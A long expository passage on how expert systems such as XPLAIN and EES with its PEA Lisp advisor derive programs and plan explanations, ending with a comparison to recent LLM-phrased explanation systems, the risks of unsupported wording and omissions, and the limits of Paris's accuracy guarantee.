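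The rationale also helps users work out where they disagree. The programmer who prefers SETQ can accept that SETF has the more general use but reject the definition that treats generality as the test of maintainability. The advice to replace RPLACA depends on the same definition, so this programmer has reason to doubt that too, but not necessarily PEA's advice about readability. Another programmer might accept the definition but keep SETQ because the program will be discarded next month. A user who saw only the rule could still refuse to follow it, but would not know which of PEA's other recommendations to question.

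### The systems built with EES

The EES group built three expert systems, which Paris describes as "demonstration-size":

- PEA.
- A prototype for diagnosing faults in local area networks, built with the Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer.
- A prototype for assisting cardiologists in an intensive-care unit, built with Cedars-Sinai Hospital in Los Angeles.

Robert Kass, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, built another expert system with EES to test the ideas in his thesis. Several other research groups adopted only the component that plans explanations.

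Network diagnosis was later one of EXPECT's test cases. Swartout and Gil describe its main application, which evaluated military plans for moving people and equipment to a crisis. It estimated how many logistics staff each plan would need and how long the move would take.

The variety of these systems is some evidence that the framework applies to more than one field, which XPLAIN's digitalis examples could not show. But Paris doesn't report any EES system going into routine use, and small prototypes reveal little about how well the program writer would handle a large body of knowledge.

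### The argument for easier maintenance

Paris argues that the same structure makes an EES system both explainable and easier to maintain. In a conventional expert system, one piece of knowledge may be spread over many rules, so anyone changing it has to find all of those rules and check how they interact with others. In EES, as in XPLAIN, the builder changes the facts or the methods and runs the program writer again.

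Explanations also help with this by letting people check the system's knowledge and reasoning in language they understand and see the effects of a change. Paris also expects that builders will be able to reuse much of the domain model and many of the plans for another application in the same field.

How much work EES saves depends on the change. To add a transformation to PEA, a builder would add a fact to the domain model, which is about as much work as adding a rule to a conventional system. EES saves more work when the builder changes a definition that many recommendations share. Suppose the builder decides that a replacement enhances maintainability only if it is at least as short as the original code, as well as more general. The builder can state this once in the EES definition, whereas in a conventional system somebody would have to review every maintainability rule, and the rules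 would not record the standard their authors had used.

However, a change in one place can still cause problems elsewhere. PEA's model also contains a direct statement that SETQ-to-SETF enhances maintainability, so a builder who changed the definition would have to check whether that statement was still true. Similarly, if a builder added a transformation that was neither local nor distributed, the statement that those two kinds cover all transformations would become false. The program writer would still divide the goal in two, and the new transformation would never appear in PEA's advice.

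Swartout and Gil recognized this problem when they designed EXPECT. They wanted users to make a change in one place and have tools guide them through its effects on the rest of the system. EXPECT does this using its design history, which records the facts each method depends on. *EXPECT in a Nutshell*, the project's overview, gives the example of a user adding a city to a transport planning program. The general description of a city may include its mayor, restaurants and subway, but the methods use only its airports and seaports, so EXPECT prompts the user only for those.

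The evidence that EES made maintenance easier was much weaker than the argument for it. Paris gives no measurements, such as how long people took to make the same change in an EES system and a conventional one, or how many mistakes they made. The best practical example is still Swartout's work on XPLAIN, in which he changed the method for assessing toxicity and kept nearly all the medical facts. But he had designed that system himself, which made it much easier to change than one written by someone else.

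The EXPECT group later began to collect the kind of data that was missing. According to the project page *Research in Knowledge Acquisition*, the group's tools record the time and type of each change users make, along with the tasks they still have to do according to EXPECT's analysis. These records could show whether people make changes faster or with fewer omissions. But they would reflect both the help users get from EXPECT's tools and the separation of facts from methods, and EES had only the separation.

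## Planning an explanation as part of a conversation

The design history behind PEA's advice to replace SETQ with SETF contains five derivation steps, the definitions they depend on, and a goal for every stage. If PEA answered a user's "Why?" by printing all of it, the answer would be faithful, but most users would stop reading before reaching the point about generality. A useful answer needs only a small part of the record, in an order people can follow, and the system needs something else to try if the user still doesn't understand.

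### Why the record is not yet an explanation

Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues (1998), in *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations*, trace this problem to MYCIN, where researchers found that paraphrasing a program's chain of reasoning does not make it easy to understand. Their program, the Security Assistant, advised software engineers on protecting a computer system's data. Its rules used a "prevent" relation with five parts: a defence, its location, the damage it prevents, the places where it prevents that damage, and any damage that would cancel the defence. The program needed all five to reason correctly, but an engineer reading an explanation usually needed only the defence and the damage.

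Barzilay and colleagues therefore gave the Security Assistant a second model of its field, used only for explanations. They based it on how an expert explained the program's reasoning to non-experts. The model ranks facts by importance, so a short explanation can leave out the minor ones. It also records which facts make no sense alone. For example, an explanation should mention that a defence prevents an attack only if it also mentions the damage the attack would cause.

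The program could write different texts from the same content. One version recommends a type of security measure for a site and offers links to further questions, such as what damage the measure prevents. Another explains in one paragraph that the measure prevents illegal logins, which may lead to illegal access, which may let someone alter a data file. Both are accurate, and the better choice depends on how much the engineer wants to know.

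EES explains from the same knowledge it uses to derive the program, not from a second model of this kind. This helps keep its explanations faithful to the program, but EES has to do more selection each time a user asks a question.

### The 1991 requirements

Moore and Paris based their nine requirements on studies of how people explain things and on their own experience building systems. The first is fidelity, which is closely tied to the need for *knowledge from multiple sources*. The explanation facility has to work out which kind of knowledge a question calls for and then extract it, such as a definition when a user asks what a word means or the execution history when a user asks what the program just did.

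Four of the requirements concern the conversation. *Naturalness* means that a text of several sentences should follow the patterns people use, and that all the answers in a conversation should fit together. *Sensitivity* means that an answer should depend on what the user knows and wants, the problem at hand, and what the system has already told the user. *Responsiveness* is the ability to take follow-up questions and to offer a different explanation when one fails. This requires *flexibility*, or having several ways to answer the same question. In Moore's studies of real advisory conversations, people seeking advice often did not understand the expert's explanation and asked about it again, which supported these requirements.

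The rest matter mainly to the people who build and maintain the system. They should be able to add new types of question (*extensibility*) and use the same explanation strategies in different fields (*portability*). Ideally the facility would also learn new strategies from experience, which Moore and Paris call *adaptive capabilities*.

By these standards XPLAIN was faithful and slightly sensitive, since it shortened its answer about calcium after explaining potassium. It was not responsive, because a physician who hadn't understood an answer couldn't ask it to rephrase.

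Moore and Paris credit EES with fidelity, naturalness, responsiveness and some kinds of sensitivity. On portability, they report reusing many strategies across the EES systems, including a system for finding faults in a space station, though they expected some fields to need their own strategies. They do not claim that EES could learn.

### How the text planner works

In EES, the *text planner* meets these requirements. It starts from a *communicative goal*, which describes an effect on the user, such as knowing what a generalized variable is. The expert system sets such a goal when it needs to ask or recommend something. When the user asks a question, a query analyzer interprets it and sets the goal.

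The planner then searches a library of strategies. Each strategy has an effect, conditions for its use, a nucleus and sometimes satellites. The *nucleus* is the part of the text most essential to the effect, and a *satellite* is a supporting part, which may be required or optional. The strategy for making a recommendation, for instance, can be paraphrased like this:

- **Effect:** the user wants to do an act.
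- **Condition:** this stretch of text is a nucleus, as it is at the start of a plan.
- **Nucleus:** recommend the act.
- **Optional satellites:** persuade the user to do the act; make the user able to do it.

The nucleus alone is still a recommendation, though the user may not accept it or know how to follow it. The satellites would have no recommendation to support without the nucleus.

Several strategies may achieve the same goal. The planner chooses among them using a *user model*, which records what the user knows and wants, and a *dialogue history* of the conversation so far. The choice also depends on how specific each strategy is and whether it requires assuming something about the user. A strategy's conditions can also refer to the user model and dialogue history. For example, to explain a concept by analogy, the planner needs a similar concept that the user knows or that has already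 come up.

The chosen strategy may set smaller goals, and the planner repeats the process until it reaches *speech acts*, such as informing, asking or recommending. A separate program called Penman turns these into English sentences. If a speech act contains a term the user doesn't know, according to the user model, the planner adds a satellite to define it.

Moore and Paris give an example in which the planner includes the optional satellite for persuasion immediately, contrasting SETQ with SETF to persuade the user. PEA's knowledge base contains many differences between the two commands, but only the generality of their use affects maintainability, so the planner selects that one. The user model indicates that this user doesn't know the term "generalized variable", so the planner adds a definition. The four resulting sentences give the recommendation, the use of SETQ, the wider use of SETF,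 and the meaning of "generalized variable".

The planner also stores the *text plan*, a tree that shows the goal behind each part of the text and the strategy chosen to achieve it. The tree also includes the alternatives the planner passed over and any assumptions it made about the user. Earlier text generators often used *schemata*, which are fixed outlines for common types of text. A schema can produce a coherent definition, but it doesn't record what each part was meant to achieve, so a program that uses one cannot reason about why an explanation failed. Paris considers it as important to record the design of an explanation as to record the design of the expert system.

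### Answering the first "Why?"

In Paris's example conversation, the planner leaves out the optional satellites. When the user asks for a more maintainable program, PEA recommends replacing `(setq x 1)` with `(setf x 1)` without giving a reason, and the user types "Why?"

The query analyzer turns this into the goal of persuading the user to make the replacement. One persuasion strategy is to show that the act serves a goal the user already has. The planner therefore searches the design history for goals that the replacement helps achieve, and finds six.

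| Goal, from most to least specific | Is it a goal of the user? |
|---|---|
| Apply the SETQ-to-SETF transformation | Not known |
| Apply local transformations whose right-hand side has a more general use than their left-hand side | Not known |
| Apply local transformations that enhance maintainability | Not known |
| Apply transformations that enhance maintainability | Not known |
| Enhance maintainability | Yes, the user chose it |
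| Enhance the program | Yes, the user is running PEA to do this |

The planner marks each of the four unknown goals as requiring an assumption rather than rejecting it outright, because the user model may be incomplete. A builder can set the planner to prefer goals that require no assumptions, which leaves the last two. The strategy's final test picks the more specific of these, "enhance maintainability", so that PEA does not explain parts of the reasoning the user already knows.

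The planner needs both tests. If it looked only for the most specific goal, PEA would answer that it was trying to apply the SETQ-to-SETF transformation, which is what it had just told the user to do. If the planner looked only for a goal the user shared, PEA might answer that it was trying to enhance the program, which would be true of every recommendation it makes.

The reply and the plan behind it have this structure:

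- Persuade the user to replace SETQ with SETF
  - Motivate the replacement by the goal of enhancing maintainability
    - Nucleus: tell the user that PEA is trying to enhance the program's maintainability
    - Satellite: explain how the replacement contributes to this
      - Nucleus: PEA is applying transformations that enhance maintainability
      - Satellite: SETQ-to-SETF is one of these transformations

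The reply is accurate but contains little that the user couldn't have guessed. Someone who asks for maintainability and receives a recommendation will assume it is meant to help with maintainability.

### The second "Why?" and "Huh?"

The user types "Why?" again, and the word could now mean at least three things:

- Why does replacing SETQ with SETF enhance maintainability?
- Why enhance maintainability by applying transformations?
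- Why is PEA trying to enhance maintainability in the first place?

MYCIN would have assumed the last meaning and moved up to the next goal, answering that PEA was trying to enhance the program. XPLAIN also moved up a level, so it would have had the same problem.

EES uses the text plan to choose among the possible meanings of the user's question. The current focus of attention is the final part of its last reply, that SETQ-to-SETF enhances maintainability, so EES takes the question to be about that statement. Paris reports that most people would read the question this way. She gives no count, but the claim is plausible because the user chose maintainability and has little reason to ask why PEA is pursuing it.

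To answer, the planner goes back to the redescription step in the design history. PEA gives the definition of a maintainability-enhancing transformation that the program writer used in that step, and adds that SETF can assign a value to any generalized variable, but SETQ only to a simple one. The user has now received the reason after asking two questions, whereas in the version that Moore and Paris present, the reason came with the recommendation.

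The user then asks what a generalized variable is. The planner defines a term when the user model marks it as unknown, so presumably either the model was wrong about this user or the planner had assumed that the user knew the term. PEA makes up for the mistake with a definition that starts from simple variables and extends the idea to storage locations named by any accessor function.

The user replies, "Huh?"

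The user's reply contains no topic or question for the query analyzer to work on. But the dialogue history shows that the goal of the last explanation was to teach the user a concept, and that the strategy was to define it. EES's rules for recovering from a failed explanation lead the planner to keep the goal and change the strategy. PEA now gives two examples of generalized variables, the two parts of a *cons* (a Lisp list cell), which are named by the functions CAR and CDR. Without a record of the goal and the strategy, PEA would have had no good way to avoid repeating the definition.

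The planner still has only rough information about what confused the user. The user may have understood everything except "accessor function", in which case the examples might help only by luck. The examples are also no use to someone who doesn't know what a cons is. A human adviser would probably ask which word the user didn't understand.

Moore and Paris left open whether a system should eventually drop things from the dialogue history in longer conversations, and when something in the history should count as part of what the user knows. If PEA defined "generalized variable" an hour ago, repeating the definition may annoy one user and help another. They also saw a trade-off in when to plan. A system can polish an entire explanation before showing it, or produce it in pieces and adjust to the user's reactions. Polishing it all first wastes effort if the user is lost after the first sentence.

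### Handing the wording to a language model

People had to write every strategy in the EES library. Large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text, can organize and phrase an explanation without such a library. *Towards LLM-generated explanations for Component-based Knowledge Graph Question Answering Systems* (2025) describes why this is appealing for a program that answers questions from a database of linked facts. Templates for explaining the program's data flows took a lot of work to maintain and extend, and each new type of data required a new template.

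In such systems, a rule-based, logical or planning program solves the problem, and the language model only has to put the result into words. This differs from asking a language model to explain its own answer, because there is a separate result to compare the explanation with.

Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, built a system of this kind for planning. Their simplest example is a parent who wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match. Dinner and the match are both in the evening, so the parent can't do both. A conventional algorithm finds the *conflicts*, the smallest sets of goals that can't all be achieved together, and the *corrections*, the smallest sets of goals to give up to make the rest achievable.

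Suppose the current plan includes the match and the parent asks, "How can I find time to cook dinner?" The system answers in three steps:

1. A language model classifies this as a "how" question about the dinner goal.
2. The algorithm calculates that the parent must give up the match.
3. A language model turns this into a sentence, such as "You'd need to cancel the sports match."

When there are many conflicts or corrections, the model in the last step also selects which to mention and summarizes them. All the language components use GPT-4.1-mini, which Fouilhé and colleagues chose to balance speed, cost and reasoning ability.

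They tested the system on 131 people recruited online, who had 15 minutes to plan a family's afternoon. The task had 19 goals, each worth points, with 224 conflicts and 313 corrections among them. One group chose from a fixed set of questions and got template answers. The other could type questions freely or pick from questions a language model suggested. The same algorithm calculated the explanations for both groups.

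| Result | Templates (65 people) | Language model (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average best score, out of a possible 27 | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| People who reached 27 | 9 | 10 |
| Average time in minutes | 14.0 | 13.9 |
| Average number of questions asked | 22.8 | 11.4 |

The language-model group rated the explanations as significantly more helpful, both for improving their plans and for making the task easier, but their plans were not significantly better. They asked half as many questions, though a single question could trigger many queries. For example, asking whether any other goal would fit made the system check every remaining goal. On average, their questions led to 41.7 separate queries.

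In the language-model group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), but the template group showed no such pattern. The conversations may have helped those who used them most, or better planners may have thought of more things to ask. The participants were not experts and did only one task, so the results may differ for professional planners, who would probably ask harder questions.

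The researchers also checked 100 questions by hand and found that the model had correctly identified both the type and the topic of 91 of them. Most of the errors caused small delays, such as an unnecessary request for clarification. A more worrying error was that the model sometimes treated a new question as a follow-up and sent it straight to the component that writes explanations, although the question needed a fresh calculation. The resulting answer may sound just like the others even though it isn't based on a new calculation.

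Fouilhé and colleagues did not measure whether the written explanations were correct, because they considered this difficult to do for a summary. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people prefer the conversational version, but it does not show how often the explanations contained unsupported statements.

### Clearer sentences and unsupported ones

Other systems provide similar evidence on clarity. In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026), a language model rewrites a logical reasoner's accounts of a robot's plans. In an evaluation with 153 pairs of plans and three levels of detail, the rewritten accounts were shorter and clearer than the originals, especially at the two more detailed levels. At the least detailed level, the originals were already brief, so there was little to improve.

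The study also found that the rewriting preserved the meaning of the originals. This is encouraging, but average similarity of meaning can be high even when one sentence is wrong. If a language model dropped "may" from XPLAIN's statement that increased automaticity "may cause" ventricular fibrillation, the sentence would keep nearly all its meaning, but the physician would read a stronger claim than the domain model contains.

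*Explainable Benchmarking through the Lense of Concept Learning* (2025) shows that such slips can mislead readers. A program found logical descriptions of the questions that a question-answering system got right or wrong, and ChatGPT translated them into English. Computer scientists used the translations to predict whether the system would answer particular questions. The researchers examined the questions that most participants got wrong and found that ChatGPT's wording had not always matched the logical description exactly.

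Omissions are a different problem, because an explanation can be incomplete even if every sentence in it is true. In *Template-based Explainable Inference over High-Stakes Financial Knowledge Graphs*, Colombo, Baldazzi and colleagues (2024) warn of "critical omissions" in explanations written by language models. Their method analyzes financial rules from the Central Bank of Italy in advance, finds a limited number of reasoning patterns, and prepares text for each. They report that the explanations are comparable in quality to a language model's and are guaranteed to be correct and complete. The bank also doesn't have to send confidential data to another company. Deriving the patterns from the rules answers much of Moore and Paris's objection to templates, as long as someone repeats the analysis whenever the rules change.

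### What the language model replaces

A comparison of EES with the planning system shows how much of the text planner's work the model has taken over.

| Task | EES | System of Fouilhé and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Work out what the user is asking | Query analyzer and text plan | Language model |
| Find the relevant result | Search of the design history and domain model | Conventional algorithm |
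| Select and order the content | Library of strategies | Language model, guided by examples |
| Remember the conversation | Dialogue history with stored text plans | Earlier messages, which the model receives with each new one |
| Write the sentences | Penman | Language model |

A program that follows explicit rules now does only the search for the relevant result. The system can handle a much wider range of questions and answers, because a user can type a question in almost any words and nobody has to write a strategy for every way of answering it.

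Using a language model to write the explanations loses the guarantee that every statement comes from the system's own knowledge. When the EES planner produces the statement that SETF has a more general use than SETQ, the supporting facts are in the domain model. A language model given the same record might add that SETF runs faster. That sentence would fit the paragraph, and a user could not tell that PEA had no such fact. The domain model in EES could still be wrong, but a false statement in an explanation came from a false statement in the knowledge base, where a builder could correct it.

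The language model also leaves no text plan. The model can respond to "Huh?" with an example, and probably handles a wider range of confused replies than EES did. But the earlier messages contain only what the model and the user wrote, so a builder can't look up what a sentence was meant to achieve or which alternatives the model considered.

A builder can recover part of the guarantee by giving the model less to do. *Ontology-Grounded, Reasoner-Verified Benchmarks for Evaluating LLM Reasoning in Scientific AI* (2026) uses a rule-based program to translate logical expressions into stiff English, then gives a language model both the expression and the translation and has it improve only the wording. Even then, the model may change the meaning. In the paper's example, the stiff version begins "something that member of crystal", which most readers would take to mean something that belongs to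 a crystal. In the smooth version, the crystal is a member of the thing. The logical expression determines which is right, but someone who sees only the finished sentence would have no reason to check it.

Another safeguard is to compare the finished text with the record. In *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026), every number in an explanation of a learned system's prediction must be traceable to a structured breakdown of that prediction, and the procedure repairs faulty training examples until they pass. A similar check could confirm the patient's calcium level, the threshold and the reduction constant in XPLAIN's account of a dose. Because it checks only numbers, it would miss a dropped "may"; catching that would require comparing each causal claim with the link in the domain model.

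## What the builders must supply, and where justification stops

Someone has to build a domain model before a sentence can be checked against it, and the check is useful only if the model is right. XPLAIN and EES require builders to supply facts about the field, general methods, and a vocabulary that the facts and methods share. They also require a program writer that can connect these. A conventional expert system can give the same advice without any of this.

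### The cost of one recommendation

A conventional system would express PEA's advice to replace SETQ with SETF as a four-word rule. Paris lists eleven statements from PEA's domain model for the worked example of this advice. The table groups them by their role in the example.

| Statements in the model | Number | Use in the example |
|---|---|---|
| A transformation has a left-hand and a right-hand side; local and distributed transformations cover them all; the definition of a maintainability-enhancing transformation; SETQ-to-SETF is one | 4 | Deriving the advice |
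| SETF can assign a value to a generalized variable; SETQ can assign one to a simple variable | 2 | Answering the second "Why?" |
| What names a storage location, a simple variable and a generalized variable; what an access function is | 4 | Defining "generalized variable" |
| A program is a decomposable object that belongs to a user | 1 | General background |

The derivation also needs two plans and the fact that maintainability is a characteristic, which is not among the eleven. Paris adds that the real representation is more complex, because builders can also restrict what can fill a role and how many things can fill it.

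The next recommendation takes much less work. To add the advice about RPLACA, a builder describes that command and its replacement and reuses the same definitions and plans. Most of the effort comes at the start, so someone with only twenty pieces of advice to encode would probably do better with plain rules.

A program can also perform very well without explicit knowledge. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, give the example of an autopilot, and point out that an ordinary payroll program embodies knowledge of accounting and taxes. But the payroll program can use that knowledge for only a narrow range of tasks. If its builders had represented the tax rules explicitly, an employee could ask it how much tax two more deductions would save. The extra modelling is worthwhile when people will ask such questions, including requests for explanation.

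Agreeing on a vocabulary took a lot of work in EES. Paris reports that the group used several knowledge representation languages during the project and wrote its own because the existing ones were not expressive enough. The vocabulary also changes over time. In his retrospective *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that the meaning of a concept tends to widen as people add to a knowledge base, an effect he had called *concept broadening*. For example, a builder might file the change from CAR to named functions under "maintainability-enhancing" because it makes programs easier to maintain. The term would then cover more than its definition, and PEA would give the old definition as the reason for advice that does not meet it. Clancey came to think that no representation, however principled, could prevent this.

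The causal model needs a suitable structure as well as correct facts. Kuipers (1984) argued that a model meant to support clear explanations should have a structure very similar to the human expert's. He analysed a physician's behaviour in detail before building a program that simulated the physician's reasoning. A builder who follows this advice has to study experts as well as textbooks.

Principles are harder to maintain than facts. In 1995 Swartout and Gil observed that existing tools let users change a system's factual knowledge but gave them little help changing its problem-solving methods. A cardiologist might have managed to add a causal link to XPLAIN's model, but would have needed Swartout's help to add a new principle for judging toxicity.

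### Swartout's argument about difficulty

An obvious objection is that automatic programming is too hard to use merely for better explanations. Swartout began by believing this. He planned to write the design records by hand and attach them to a program that he would also write by hand. He changed his mind as the work went on, and his reasons amount to an argument with three premises:

1. Explanations should come from something like an understanding of the program, and not from stored text.
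2. This requires facts and principles represented well enough to show why each step of the program is there.
3. A program writer needs much the same facts and principles.

He concluded that someone who has done the work in the second premise can get the program written with little extra effort, and that nobody is likely to find an easier way to produce explanations of this kind. He offered both conclusions as conjecture ("I suspect this is true in general") based on his experience with one system.

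The argument depends mostly on the third premise. A handwritten record only has to cover the steps the program takes, but a program writer has to find those steps and reject the wrong ones. XPLAIN's toxicity principle needed a test to stop digitalis from counting as a factor that makes digitalis more dangerous. A person writing the record by hand would never have thought to exclude this. Still, the principle needed only three such tests, so the premise holds up fairly well in this case.

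The claim that deriving a program is little harder than explaining it has had little testing on difficult cases. XPLAIN's program writer could not backtrack, choose between implementations or make code efficient, which are among the things that make automatic programming difficult. Swartout intended to write the pharmacokinetic model by hand. To derive it, XPLAIN would have needed a representation of how the body absorbs and removes a drug, and principles for turning that into equations. Deriving the model might also have been little harder than explaining its equations, but he did not try it.

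Even if the argument is right, the method could still take a lot of effort. Let *K* be the effort of representing the knowledge that explanations need, *W* the extra effort of getting the program written from it, and *R* the effort of writing ordinary rules. Swartout claims that *W* is small compared with *K*. A builder deciding whether to use the method has to compare *K* + *W* with *R*, and for the advice about SETF, *K* is far larger than *R*.

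Swartout also considered starting from an existing program and working backwards to the principles behind it. He argued that the analysing program would need facts and principles of about the same size and scope as XPLAIN's, and that one piece of code might fit several of them. This route would therefore not reduce *K*.

The systems give only a rough idea of how much work the modelling takes. Swartout reports that XPLAIN's knowledge was enough to generate all the examples in his 1983 article, and some others that were "quite similar". The EES group produced three demonstration-size systems in about eight years, but spent much of that time on the framework and the text planner. Paris calls capturing a system's complete design rationale "a daunting task" and explains that EES captured only the parts that mattered for explanation. Neither she nor Swartout reports how many hours any knowledge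 base took. In both projects the people who designed the program writer also guided the modelling, so the effort an outside team would need is unknown.

Making knowledge explicit can also make a program less robust. Clancey's example is NEOMYCIN's metarule to generalize questions, which means asking about a broad topic before a narrow one. A builder might replace this metarule with the conditions that justify it, such as that the physician is in a hurry and the finding is rare. The program would then need data on how common each finding is and whether the physician is in a hurry. If either were missing, it would not apply the rule even where the rule would have helped, so the original metarule, which omits these conditions, works in more situations.

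### Circuits and clinical associations

How much work a domain model takes depends heavily on whether the field already has one. For a system that diagnoses faults in an electronic circuit, Paris suggests that the domain model might contain the circuit's schematic and descriptions of how its devices behave. Engineers need both to build the circuit, which means much of the builder's work is translating existing documents.

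In *Causal Reasoning and Rationalization in Electronics*, de Kleer set out to formalize the arguments that engineers use to understand a circuit. Such an argument is a sequence of changes in the circuit's quantities, each caused by earlier ones. He found that what counts as a direct cause depends largely on the point of view taken in the analysis, and that one circuit can have several conflicting causal arguments. In an amplifier with feedback, for example, an engineer might conclude from one chain of events that a voltage rises, and from another, through the feedback path, that it falls. According to de Kleer, an engineer who knows or measures the circuit's actual behaviour can identify the correct argument.

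A cardiologist has fewer such measurements, and often no complete chain to test. For example, the cardiologists whom Swartout consulted used experience, not physiology, to sort the signs of toxicity into three classes. MYCIN's certainty factors of .4, .2 and .1 for three bacteria also came from experience.

Swartout and Stephen Smoliar worked on this gap between causal reasoning and what experts actually do. Their 1989 chapter, *Explanation: A Source of Guidance for Knowledge Representation*, cites their 1987 paper, *Explaining the Link Between Causal Reasoning and Expert Behavior*. If explanation guides knowledge representation, as the chapter's title says, a builder may have reason to record a causal link that the expert never consults, because a user will ask about it.

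In the digitalis program, the link between the causal model and the physician's habits varies. The two agree on the sensitivities. The model can also explain why digitalis produces extra heartbeats, but not why a physician should count them as a moderately specific sign of toxicity, because it does not include how often other conditions produce them.

Where the causal explanation is missing, the builder has two options, both unsatisfactory. The builder can enter the association as a fact, as Swartout did with his labels. The program then follows the expert, but when a user asks for the reason, the explanation ends almost immediately at the label. Or the builder can construct a causal account and derive the program from it. The user then gets a longer explanation, but the program may no longer give the advice the expert would. Stephen Pauker's discomfort with the first version of the toxicity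 code was a warning of this.

### Where the answers run out

Even with a good model, a user who keeps asking why will eventually reach something that the builder or programmer simply supplied. Built-in operations, such as multiplying two numbers, are the least troublesome of these because a physician is unlikely to ask why XPLAIN multiplies correctly.

The numerical constants the builder enters matter much more. The old Advisor and XPLAIN's examples use different numbers for calcium, and a starting dose of 0.25 illustrates the effect of this difference.

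| Serum calcium | Old Advisor (above 10, multiply by 0.75) | XPLAIN's example (above 11, multiply by 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 9.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10.5 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| 13 | 0.1875 | 0.20 |

A patient with a calcium level of 10.5 gets a quarter less of the drug under one rule than under the other. The same causal justification fits both rules, so it doesn't help a physician choose between them. A builder could attach a clinical study to each constant, so that the physician would at least know where to look for evidence.

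Justification also stops at the principles. XPLAIN has nothing from which it could derive the toxicity principle, and PEA has no reason for its definition of maintainability. Paris defends stopping here because users often share the general principles already and want to know why a particular finding or laboratory value matters for this patient. Her argument is plausible for the idea that a vulnerable patient should get less of a dangerous drug, but less so for PEA's definition, since she expects some readers to disagree with the advice that depends on it.

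Justification also stops at the facts of the domain model. A physician who asks why digitalis increases automaticity will get no further explanation, because the simplified model has no links beneath that one. As with Clancey's tetracycline rule, adding the underlying chemistry would only move the end point down. The practical aim is to stop at statements the intended users can judge for themselves, which differ between a student and a cardiologist.

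### What "guaranteed to be accurate" can mean

Paris writes that explanations from EES are "always guaranteed to be accurate", even after a builder changes the system, because EES builds every explanation from the same knowledge as its advice. Her claim is true in only one sense, as a hypothetical mistake in XPLAIN's model can show.

Suppose a builder means to enter "decreased serum potassium causes increased automaticity" but types "increased" instead of "decreased". The program writer still finds a match for the toxicity principle. It prompts the builder for the level at which potassium counts as high, and the builder, working through a long list of prompts, enters 5.0. The finished advisor now reduces the dose for patients with high potassium but not for those with low potassium.

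For a patient with a potassium level of 2.9, the original rule would reduce the dose from 0.25 to 0.20, but the advisor leaves it at 0.25. If the physician types "why?" when the advisor asks for the potassium level, the answer is that increased potassium causes increased automaticity, which may cause ventricular fibrillation, and that digitalis also increases automaticity. The advice is dangerous even though every sentence of the explanation matches the domain model and the code.

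So the guarantee covers whether an explanation matches the knowledge base, but not whether the knowledge base is right about the patient. It holds only if the routines that turn the record into English work correctly and someone reruns the program writer after each change to the knowledge base. If a builder edited PEA's definition of maintainability without rerunning the program writer, PEA could presumably quote the new definition to support advice it had derived from the old one.

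The explanation gives the physician a chance to catch the mistake. A cardiologist who reads that high potassium increases automaticity will probably object, but a tired junior doctor may find the answer reassuring because it looks like a sound medical reason.

Recorded justifications can also help after a failure. *Representation and Use of Explicit Justifications for Knowledge Base Refinement* (1985) describes a program that uses the recorded support for its beliefs and a classification of error types to narrow down which beliefs could explain an observed mistake, then uses this short list to focus a discussion with the specialist. In the potassium example, the list would include one causal link, the threshold and the toxicity principle, and it would be easy to see that the link was reversed. However, the list can only include what somebody wrote down.

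### Clancey's reassessment

In his 1981 report on MYCIN, Clancey held that the program's associations between findings and diagnoses could be supported only by appealing to the underlying disease models. He and his colleagues had thought of this support as "an objective documentation for why a rule is correct," but by 1993 he preferred to call it a *design rationale*, an account that people use to develop better models over time.

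This follows from a change in how he saw the knowledge base. As a young researcher he had labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". He later thought a more accurate label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know." The builders had thought they were passing on knowledge that experts already had, but they were making new models. He recalls how much effort it took between 1975 and 1977 to create and test versions of one structure in MYCIN, which no expert had ready to hand over, for reasoning about several cultures taken from the same part of the body at different times.

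If a knowledge base is a model people made for a purpose, justifying it cannot prove it correct. Clancey argues that people can produce any number of rationalizations for or against a representation as circumstances change. A useful rationale should therefore describe what was wrong with the previous model, given how people had used it. A good example is Swartout's note that myxedema does not belong with the sensitivities because it slows the removal of digitalis. Another is his proposal to keep old versions of the advisor and record why each one changed.

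Clancey's view fits some kinds of knowledge better than others. It fits the decision to define maintainability by generality, because the best definition depends on who will maintain the program. It fits less well with the claim that low potassium makes the heart more sensitive to digitalis, which is true or false regardless of what anyone uses the advisor for. A justification that cites this link doesn't prove the rule, but evidence can refute the link. Clancey's view applies more to the decisions around the link, such as which causes to include and how finely to divide them.

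He still accepted much of the earlier work. He valued the division into strategy, structure and support because it shows how a change to the facts, the general theory or the inference procedure affects the others. He wanted to add knowledge of the model's limits. A student who learns NEOMYCIN's classification of diseases should also learn why people classify diseases at all, where experts disagree about it and when it misleads. If he had thought this way in 1975, he writes, he would have given MYCIN to medical students and challenged them to find clinical cases where it failed and explain why. An XPLAIN-style record would help by showing the students which assumptions to attack.

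He also thought that practitioners and users might maintain a knowledge base together instead of receiving it from technicians. More people would then share the work of modelling, but the work would continue because every new use may reveal another shortcoming.

### Language models as drafters

A builder can now give a language model a pharmacology chapter and ask it to draft causal links, a hierarchy of concepts or a set of rules. This could save a lot of reading and typing. The specialist still has to check the draft, and even small error rates matter because of how XPLAIN combines facts.

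XPLAIN's calcium check depends on at least four statements: calcium increases automaticity, digitalis increases automaticity, automaticity may lead to fibrillation, and the effects of calcium and digitalis are additive. Suppose that each drafted statement has a 95 percent chance of being right, an invented figure, and that errors are independent. The chance that all four are right is

0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

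so nearly one such check in five would contain a mistake. Checks also share statements. The link from digitalis to automaticity supports the potassium and calcium checks alike, and an error there would spoil both.

The reviewer cannot tell in advance which statements are wrong, so has to read them all and look for what is missing. Software can find some faults, such as a goal that no plan matches. It would not find the reversed potassium link, which is well formed and leads to a program that runs.

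In *Explainable Benchmarking through the Lense of Concept Learning*, ChatGPT made slips in turning logic into English. Drafting a domain model is the reverse task, so the error rate may be quite different. But mistranslating a fact has worse consequences than mistranslating an explanation, because it changes the system's advice as well as misleading readers, and the system will then explain that advice faithfully.

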